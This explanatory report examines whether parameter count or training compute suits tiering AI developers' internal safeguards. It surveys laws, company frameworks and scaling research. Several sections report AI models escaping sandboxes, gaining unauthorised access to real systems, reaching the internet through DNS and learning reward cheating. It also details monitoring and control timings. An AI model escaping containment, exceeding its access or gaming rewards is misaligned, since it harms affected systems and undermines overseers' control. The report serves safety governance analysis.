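# Model Scale as a Basis for Tiering Safeguards in AI Development

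## What are internal safeguards, and what does "scale" measure?

Internal safeguards are the protections an AI developer puts around its own models while it trains, tests and uses them internally. They exist because a model can do harm before its release by running code on the company's machines, reaching the internet from a test environment, or picking up credentials it wasn't meant to have. Internal misbehaviour means unauthorised or harmful action of this sort, whether the model is run by the developer or by an outside tester on its behalf.

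Developers sort this work into safeguard tiers, which are levels of required protection, so they need a rule for assigning work to tiers. Model size is an obvious candidate because larger models can generally do more and developers already know how large their models are. But "size" has two meanings, and a model can be larger than another in one sense and smaller in the other.

### Where the risk arises and what contains it

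The unit that gets a tier is a workload: one training run, evaluation or internal use, with its own model, tools, permissions and environment.

In training, most of the worry is about reinforcement learning (RL), a stage in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. RL is part of post-training, which is everything after the first large pass over data (pre-training). During RL the model takes actions, such as writing and executing code, and it can learn to cheat where a task has a loophole. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, froze changes to its RL environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than a tenth of those in use for faults ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks.

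Another reason evaluations are risky is that testers often switch off the usual safeguards, because a model's refusal to hack doesn't show whether it could. Anthropic adds that hacking tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times, which gives a rare lapse many chances to happen.

Staff also use models in their everyday work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read proprietary code, write experimental code and launch training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term "privileged tasks" for uses that shape the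 developer's own research and infrastructure. These include generating training data and evaluating other models, so a model doing them helps to build or check its successor.

The basic protection in all these settings is isolation. A sandbox is a closed computing environment where a model can run code without affecting anything outside. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the rules the company adopted after its models broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026. The first is stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs model-written code. Network limits back up the sandbox. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and OpenAI designed its controls so that one compromised workload cannot by itself open a route to the internet.

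Monitoring covers what isolation misses. In OpenAI's version, lightweight detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more compute. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

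Two further protections are restricting access to a model's weights and requiring human approval. The weights are the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the file can run the model elsewhere without safeguards, so Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to it. Human approval can apply to a single action or to a whole project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes requiring a person's consent before a model executes code and limiting how long it may operate alone. For whole projects, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

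Applying all of these safeguards to everything would take a lot of compute, time and staff. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much inference compute (the computation a trained model uses while working) as the work being monitored. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The Frontier Model Forum notes that human review is slow and hard to scale. Safeguards also slow safety research. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads into the new environments first, which suggests that they had also been on hold.

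Companies handle this trade-off differently. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, one developer reported no formal risk-management requirements for internal use, while another reported putting the same effort into managing risks from internal and external use.

### Two measures of size

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large set of numbers, called parameters, that are arranged in a particular architecture and adjusted during training. Parameter count is how many of these numbers the model has. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, not the number per second, and is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed.

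A standard approximation connects the two measures:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training. The formula goes back to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. The forward pass, which makes the prediction, uses two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, uses about four. The formula slightly underestimates the total. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations in more detail for three Llama 2 models and got totals 12 to 20 per cent above 6ND. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing models that differ tenfold in compute.

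The word "active" matters a great deal. In a dense model every parameter works on every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so most of its parameters sit idle at any moment. Compare a dense model of 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, with a mixture-of-experts model that has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

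6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The mixture-of-experts model has fourteen times as many parameters as the other model but used less than half the training compute. A company that gave strict protection to "the bigger model" would have to specify whether it meant parameters or compute. Using all one trillion parameters in the compute formula gives 9.3 × 10²⁵, which is 31 times too high. That error would put the model over the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act, although its actual compute is well below it.

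The trillion-parameter design is real. *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026) lists Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the same total and active parameter counts. Parameter count and training compute differ more in how they rank other published models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *UberWeb* (2026) gives the same figure for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The first model is therefore 86 times the size of the second by total parameters, but about the same size by training compute.

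Training compute is itself ambiguous, because it can be counted with or without post-training. Including RL requires extra terms in the formula. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each token during RL, another for a reference model to score it, and the usual compute for training on it. This comes to about 10N per token, compared with 6N in pre-training. Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out, because they found that fine-tuning usually took around 1 per cent of the compute of pre-training, and developers repeat it so often that measuring each round would be impractical. Yet they also cite estimates that post-training improvements can do as much for a model's abilities as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Their 1 per cent figure also dates from 2024, and OpenAI now plans and postpones RL runs as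 frontier projects in their own right, so the case for ignoring post-training has probably weakened.

Outsiders seldom have either figure for closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. When people call such a model "small", they often mean that it belongs to the company's cheaper product line. The companies' own terms are not much more exact. Anthropic writes of "Opus-class" and "Mythos-class" models, and OpenAI requires its new monitoring for models "of Sol capability or higher", Sol being one of its own models. A low price is weak evidence of low training compute. Running a model takes roughly 2N operations per token, so price depends more on the number of active parameters than on how long the developer trained them, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens is still cheap to run. A developer can still tier its own work by scale, since it knows its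 own numbers, but it is hard for anyone else to tell from public incidents whether scale would have been a good guide.

### Capability, propensity and affordances

Scale describes a model, but the harm a workload can do depends on more than the model. It depends on capability, propensity, and affordances. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software. Propensity is how often it does something it is able to do, in given circumstances. Affordances are the tools, credentials, network access, and time the workload gives the model, and the number of copies running at once. Informally, risk is more like the product of the three than their sum. A model that is very good at hacking but has no inclination to attack anything poses little risk, and so does an equally skilled but reckless model in a sandbox, provided it can't escape.

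All three contributed to an incident that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during a hacking evaluation at an outside tester. The models had the skill to do it, and they were willing to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow goal, which the company calls recklessness. Somebody had also left the internet connection open by mistake. If it had been closed, the same models could not have reached those systems over the internet.

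A model's propensity to misbehave can also change while its size stays the same. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real RL environments that rewarded cheating, then placed it in simulated versions of that summer's incidents, with another language model simulating the outside world. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated infrastructure. Before that training, the same model misbehaved far less. A system based on parameter count would have put both versions in the same tier.

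Scale is most directly related to capability, but even that connection is indirect. Heim and Koessler write that training compute correlates with loss (the model's prediction error), loss with capability, and capability with risk, each imperfectly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise considers capability an imperfect proxy for risk and compute a more distant one. Both works are aimed at regulators and recommend compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, which is less demanding than choosing safeguards for a particular workload.

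### What a tiering criterion has to do

A good criterion for sorting workloads tracks risk, is available before the work begins, is easy to measure, is hard to game, and makes errors that the developer can tolerate. The first four requirements come, with small changes, from the six features that Heim and Koessler attribute to training compute. The other two features are that outsiders can verify compute and that it rises with a developer's resources. Those matter to a government that wants to spare small firms, but much less to a company sorting its own projects.

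A sandbox only helps if it is in place before a model escapes, so developers need a measure they can use early. A developer can estimate training compute from the planned architecture and data before training starts, but capability tends to become clear later. OpenAI concluded only on August 7, 2026 that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical hacking ability, and then extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Compute is also easier to estimate. Multiplying three numbers takes a minute, whereas a capability score depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out the most a model can do.

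Safeguard criteria can be gamed within a company as well as between companies and regulators, even when no one acts in bad faith. A team with a deadline has an incentive to classify its own workload as harmless. Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed automated warnings about RL environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. Criteria that require more judgement leave more room for such misclassification. Training compute is relatively hard to game because, as Heim and Koessler point out, a developer using a fixed algorithm cannot reduce compute without losing capability, whereas it can often nudge a benchmark score.

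A criterion can err by putting a dangerous workload in a lax tier or a harmless one in a strict tier. OpenAI's earlier monitoring concentrated on staff use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, which the company considered its highest-risk work, but did not cover all other runs that used tools. Anthropic says its security drive in spring 2026 missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Both developers had considered where the danger lay but left gaps elsewhere.

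Protecting a workload too much usually does less harm than protecting it too little. Suppose a serious breach would cost a hundred times as much as strict protection for one workload, and that the protection would reliably prevent it. Strict protection is then worthwhile if the chance of a breach exceeds 1 per cent, so a sensible developer will over-protect many workloads that would have turned out fine. But over-protecting many workloads can overload the people who review them. Anthropic's flagged environments each needed a person to rule on them, and by spring 2026 problems were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. If a tier includes nearly every workload, reviewers have little time for each one, including the dangerous ones. Over-protection is tolerable because a developer can undo it. Heim and Koessler would allow precautions based on compute on the condition that the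 developer may drop them once closer study finds them unnecessary.

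## What do laws and company rules tier by today?

Legislators use training compute as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler recommended. Companies mostly base their internal safeguards on what a model can do and, since the summer of 2026, on what it can access in a particular workload.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can argue that its model doesn't carry systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, based on factors such as its parameter count, benchmark results, autonomy, the tools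 it can use and its number of users.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report before releasing a new one and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. No California official can designate a smaller model for coverage, as the European Commission can, so SB 53 does not cover models below 10²⁶ operations, even if they are highly capable at hacking.

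New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and uses the same figure. Kwon and Casper found its provisions on internal use nearly identical to California's. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

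These thresholds determine whom the law regulates. They don't grade safeguards inside a company, and they would do so poorly because a threshold of 10²⁶ can't separate two models that are both above it. For grading, the same laws rely on capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, quotes the relevant passages. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice, a detailed set of commitments for complying with the Act, agree to define their risk tiers by model capabilities, and may also include propensities and risk estimates. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

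OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address the EU and California laws, and keeps it separate from its own Preparedness Framework. The legal document covers the models those laws define, mostly those above the compute thresholds. In it, the company notes that the Preparedness Framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". The tiers in the legal document are also based on capability. A model in the lowest cyber tier offers about as much help as public sources do, while one in the highest can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The document covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

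### How the laws treat internal use

Laws that attach most of their duties to a product's release are hard to apply to internal deployment. The EU Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", but it regulates general-purpose models when a provider places them "on the market". Kwon and Casper argue that one of the Act's recitals mostly closes this gap. Under that recital, a model should count as being on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Connecting a model to internal tools would usually meet this condition.

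A developer must give the regulator a detailed model report only when it places a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, officials mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. Kwon and Casper also point out that the Code of Practice lets developers define the tiers, so a developer could describe its internal environment as low-risk and protect it less.

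The two state laws require a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use. They also require the developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively," which might refer to months of use, the volume of work, or how much staff depend on the model. By contrast, a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment wouldn't reach a 10²⁶ FLOP system that a company kept for automating its own research.

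Rules can also miss changes made after a system is assessed. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do far more than the version assessed, yet no new disclosure is due if the company regards each change as immaterial. A compute threshold doesn't catch these changes, because the model crossed it at the start and stays above it. The EU's Code handles this better because changes in training compute, inference compute or affordances can each trigger a new evaluation, but the provider still judges whether its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined".

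Regulators also have to find the models a law covers. Whether a law applies depends partly on training compute, but officials often can't demand that figure until they know the law applies. They can learn from New York's register which developers to ask, but not what systems those developers run internally. The quarterly reports contain summaries without the underlying test results, and neither state can check those summaries independently.

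### What company frameworks tier by

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if, with tools but without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction.

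High capability mainly triggers requirements before release. OpenAI also wants security controls during development, and a model that is High in cybersecurity needs protections against misalignment (acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI worries that a model able to evade sandboxes or monitoring, and to act alone for long periods, could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Critical capability requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The company commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

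Neither threshold refers to parameters or FLOP. In explaining why it updated the framework, OpenAI said that advances in reasoning had begun to unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which suggests why a compute threshold would have suited the framework badly.

Meta gives compute a small, specific role. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff planning a new model record its expected compute, anticipated capabilities, intended uses, input and output types, and planned deployment. They use this information to choose a "reference class" of comparable models. Using compute at this stage is sensible because there is no model to test yet. Throughout development, staff compare the new model with the reference class to help anticipate risks and decide what to test.

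Meta's safeguards depend on test results. Meta evaluates a version of the model without safety mitigations, and two senior officials assign it a risk level based on how much it would contribute to specific catastrophic scenarios. Compute can also trigger a new preparedness report, if a significant update to a released model used substantially more compute than all the training behind the last reported version. Other possible triggers are crossing a risk threshold and adding tools or code execution that materially raise dangerous capabilities.

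*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as of December 2025. Nine of the policies have capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pairs "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards", so models that can do more in a dangerous field need stronger protection. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does much the same with "Critical Capability Levels", which the company sets by identifying the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. These levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. NVIDIA's policy also considers intended use and autonomy, which brings it closer to assessing a workload.

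No developer in METR's comparison appears to tier its internal safeguards by parameter count or training compute alone, and neither OpenAI nor Meta does so in the documents described here. A company could have an unpublished rule of that kind. Under the published policies, developers use compute to help decide when to evaluate a model and what to compare it with, but they base its level of protection on its capabilities.

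### OpenAI's rules of August 2026

These frameworks assign a level to a model. In August 2026, OpenAI began to set rules for workloads too, after its models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It promised stricter controls for "higher-capability models and associated activities" and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. Fuller rules followed on August 18. The table lists each measure and its basis, starting with an emergency measure from July.

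| Measure | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency pause in research clusters | Frontier models in runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Model class and affordances |
| Stronger sandboxes | Workloads that execute model-written or other untrusted code, and software that model outputs could compromise | Affordances |
| Tighter network isolation | Higher-risk and untrusted workloads | Workload |
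| Required monitoring | RL training and evaluations with tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher" | Capability relative to a named model, type of work, and tools |
| Wider monitoring | All use of Astra with tools | Capability finding for one named model, and tools |
| Strictest security | Workloads involving Astra | Capability finding for one named model |
| Strictest security | Workloads involving cyber models | Specialisation |
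| Strictest security | All other cyber-related workloads | Task, whichever model performs it |
| Alignment techniques at more stages of training | RL runs on the most capable models | Capability |
| Hold | The largest planned frontier RL run | Scale of the run |

The phrase "of Sol capability or higher" makes one model the standard for others. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, so the monitoring rule starts well below Critical. Researchers can apply this standard quickly because they already have a feel for what Sol can do. It is less clear how to treat a model that is better than Sol at hacking but worse at everything else, and OpenAI doesn't explain how staff should make the comparison.

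The security rules partly cover that case. A specialised cyber model gets the strictest protection even if it is weaker than Sol overall, and so does an ordinary model working on a hacking task. The second rule is the clearest departure from tiering by model, since the same model could change tiers when its task changes. Some work still gets lighter treatment. For example, a model somewhat weaker than Sol that is learning to use office software through RL needs a strong sandbox if it runs its own code, but the August monitoring requirement doesn't apply to it.

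The rules refer to Astra by name, but its treatment rests on a judgement about capability. Once OpenAI had decided that Astra might be Critical, nobody had to argue about whether a particular Astra experiment was dangerous enough to qualify, but many harmless experiments had to wait too. On August 18, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads on pause until it could move them into environments that met the new standard.

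OpenAI's statements leave open how far these measures were a response to the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underscored their urgency. OpenAI's own announcement gives both the incident and Astra's test results as reasons for the work.

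### The hold on the largest run

OpenAI did base one decision in August on scale. It kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. The company wanted to use the smaller work to see how its models behaved, check that its safeguards held, and gather more evidence of alignment before proceeding.

The largest run has the least precedent, so its result is the hardest to predict, and mistakes in a smaller run should be easier to contain. OpenAI also had new reason to distrust its predictions. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, by the journalist 杨, reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, admitted OpenAI had underestimated the model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Because of this, OpenAI hadn't applied a monitoring tool it already had, which could detect what a model intended to do, to the evaluation that led to the break-in.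 Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that no single event had decided the slowdown. Capabilities were rising faster than researchers expected, and various results showed some degree of misalignment. If a developer can't trust its forecast of what a run will produce, it still knows the size of the run in advance.

The plan has a difficulty because it depends on the smaller runs being informative about the larger one. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in September, when it wrote that AI safety cases are hard to make rigorous because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If new behaviour emerges at each level, a clean record in the smaller runs is encouraging but can't show that the larger run will be safe. Smaller runs can still reveal a leaky sandbox or a monitor that misses things, and those faults would matter at any size.

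The hold is also narrower than a general rule, because OpenAI applied it to one run, chosen by its rank among planned runs, and gave no figure in FLOP. "Largest" presumably refers to the run's compute, which isn't the same as model size, since two RL runs on an identical model can differ greatly in length. Smaller runs that used code, tools or Astra still needed the sandboxes, monitoring and security that went with those features. OpenAI therefore used scale to decide which run should wait, but based the safeguards for the runs that went ahead on capability, tools and task.

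### Revisions from September to December 2026

OpenAI stopped work again in the autumn, this time selecting models by capability. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that on September 20 an agent working on a search task in training exploited a badly configured network system, the one that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the task ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers.

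On September 28, OpenAI proposed safety documentation for any frontier RL run, not only the largest. The company was still writing the framework that would make this a formal rule.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, organises safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞, the protections differ by stage because each stage exposes the model to different things.

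During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring to prevent harm because it doesn't trust alignment to do so. It trains frontier models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts the security team and automatically stops the work. A central "Control Room" can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

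When OpenAI deploys a model internally, staff use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI treats this as a large change in risk. Before a model leaves isolation, it has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it, some of which replay records of past coding work. After that, OpenAI relies more on alignment, automated filters and monitoring. A model could therefore move from one set of safeguards to another while its parameters and training compute stay the same.

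OpenAI doesn't cite model size in its reasons for strict control in research either. Its reasons are that research models haven't finished their safety training, that they take large numbers of actions in training that no person checks individually, and that researchers sometimes set them up on a larger scale than any public product, as when OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Scale in this last reason means the number of copies, which belongs with affordances rather than model size.

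Under the November rules, OpenAI monitors all "frontier" model inference in research and internal deployment, a much broader share than in August. Staff no longer have to decide whether a frontier workload is risky enough to monitor. The rules still depend on which models count as frontier, and that will be hardest to decide for smaller models.

A different use of scale has come up in talks about industry-wide limits. OpenAI's November 30 essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Pachocki has suggested measuring such a limit by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next token after pre-training. Developers would agree not to pass a first limit until their monitoring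 had reached a specified milestone. Extra pre-training compute generally improves perplexity, so limiting it would restrict something close to scale, even though perplexity isn't a count of parameters or FLOP.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 that each company measures the score on its own private code, so the results cannot be compared. He also warned that developers under a cap on pre-training would put more compute into RL, which "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, for example, have almost the same pre-training loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scores 142.5. The proposed limit would have missed this difference because it arose after pre-training.

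## How well does training compute predict capability?

Compute thresholds in law and OpenAI's hold on its largest run both rest on the idea that more training compute makes a more capable model. A model trained with a thousand times the compute of another will almost certainly be better at most things. But a developer sorting its own models into tiers usually has to compare models trained with much more similar amounts of compute, and compute is a much weaker guide to capability there.

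### The case for compute

Scaling laws are equations that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues published a widely used one in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, and N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model became, and the other two terms shrink as the developer adds parameters and data. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this regularity lets a developer estimate how much a model will improve before starting an expensive training run.

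Loss isn't the same as capability, so predicting capability requires connecting the two. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related training compute to test scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main test was MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Among models from the same developer and period, they found that ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a model's score, corrected for guessing, from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

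Compute mattered most among the best models. The top model in the first year of Mertens and colleagues' data was Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 per cent. The top model in the last nine months was GPT-4.5, which scored 85 per cent with roughly 5,000 times the training compute. They attribute 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance to scale, and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's. Their compute figures for closed models are estimates made from outside the companies, but scale was still the dominant factor when they left those models out.

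Compute may also be a better guide to what a model could do after post-training than to how it performs straight after pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the high end of the scores that post-trained models reach for a given amount of pre-training compute. This upper boundary rises steadily with compute, whereas the scores of models before post-training often don't. The boundary is arguably what matters for safeguards, because a single round of post-training may bring an unimpressive model up to it.

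Scaling laws predict a model's average error, but not which skills it will have. A training run larger than any before it is therefore the most likely to produce a skill that nobody has yet written a test for.

Heim and Koessler recommended compute as a first filter for these reasons, and because FLOP are easy to count and the result is hard to dispute. The main risk with such a filter is that a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because no one then examines it more closely.

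### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known argument against relying on fixed compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold fixed in FLOP will soon be outdated. Her evidence included recent small models that beat much larger ones from a year or two before. She also pointed to better data, fine-tuning and extra computation when the model is used, which can improve a model a lot while adding little to its FLOP count. She preferred thresholds that adjust as models change, for example by covering a top percentile of each year's models, and wanted regulators to combine compute with other measures of risk.

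Heim and Koessler had conceded that compute is an imperfect proxy. The two sides differ mainly over how much error is acceptable in a first filter, and later data partly supports each. Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45 per cent among 122 models from major developers. That is a lot for a single number available before the model exists, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

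Compute also predicts some abilities better than others. When *Prescriptive Scaling* reduced many benchmarks to a few underlying factors, only the first clearly rose with pre-training compute. Similarly, in *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), parameter count explained 81 per cent of the variance in how many facts models had memorised but only about half of the variance in their linguistic competence. Neither result is about hacking, but if hacking skill depends heavily on something that doesn't improve with compute, ranking models by compute would be unreliable in the domain that worries developers most.

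Even a good measure of general capability can rank models in the wrong order for a specific skill. *AI software progress*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, gives an example from September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the group's overall capability index, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164.

### Better algorithms

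Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Suppose the amount needed falls threefold each year. A result that took 10²⁶ FLOP would then need, three years later,

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ = 10²⁶ ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

After about two years, a model just large enough to be covered by California's law would have an equally capable successor trained with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

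Threefold is a fairly cautious assumption. The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. This figure is only partly about training, because Tadepalli was asking how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run and so gave half the weight to a measure of inference compute.

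Estimates for training alone are mostly higher. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold a year from a 2024 study. Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last periods in their data, or a little over threefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a sixfold estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho guesses tenfold with post-training included, and gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

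The highest figure is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match a level of capability falls after someone first reaches it.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | FLOP needed after three years for a result that took 10²⁶ |
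|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold | Worked example above | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast, because a single A100 chip at full speed could do that much arithmetic in about two and a half weeks. The rate of catching up seen over short periods probably can't continue for three years.

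The estimates vary so much because the data is thin. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models reach top scores on benchmarks too quickly for any one test to track progress for long. Ho also criticizes his own earlier work for assuming that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the estimated growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

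Algorithmic progress also appears to depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer training methods at different scales. Replacing an LSTM, an older type of network, with a modern Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If this trend continues, new methods benefit the largest runs much more than small ones, which would strengthen the case for monitoring large runs. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about frontier models depend on extrapolating the trend to runs that use 100,000 times more compute.

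*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that regulators will have to lower compute thresholds as algorithms improve, and that these thresholds could become useless if a consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A developer has an easier job because it can set its threshold relative to its own recent runs and revise it whenever its methods change, which is close to what Hooker proposed for the industry. It does have to make those revisions, since a threshold that suited last year's training recipe will be too lenient for this year's.

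### Better data and distillation

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data. Ho argues that if efficiency improved tenfold a year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ a millionfold in efficiency, and their designs aren't different enough to account for that. Over the same years, developers moved from raw web text to filtered and synthetic data aimed at the tasks they cared about, and began spending billions of dollars on it. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than algorithms whose benefits appear at large scale.

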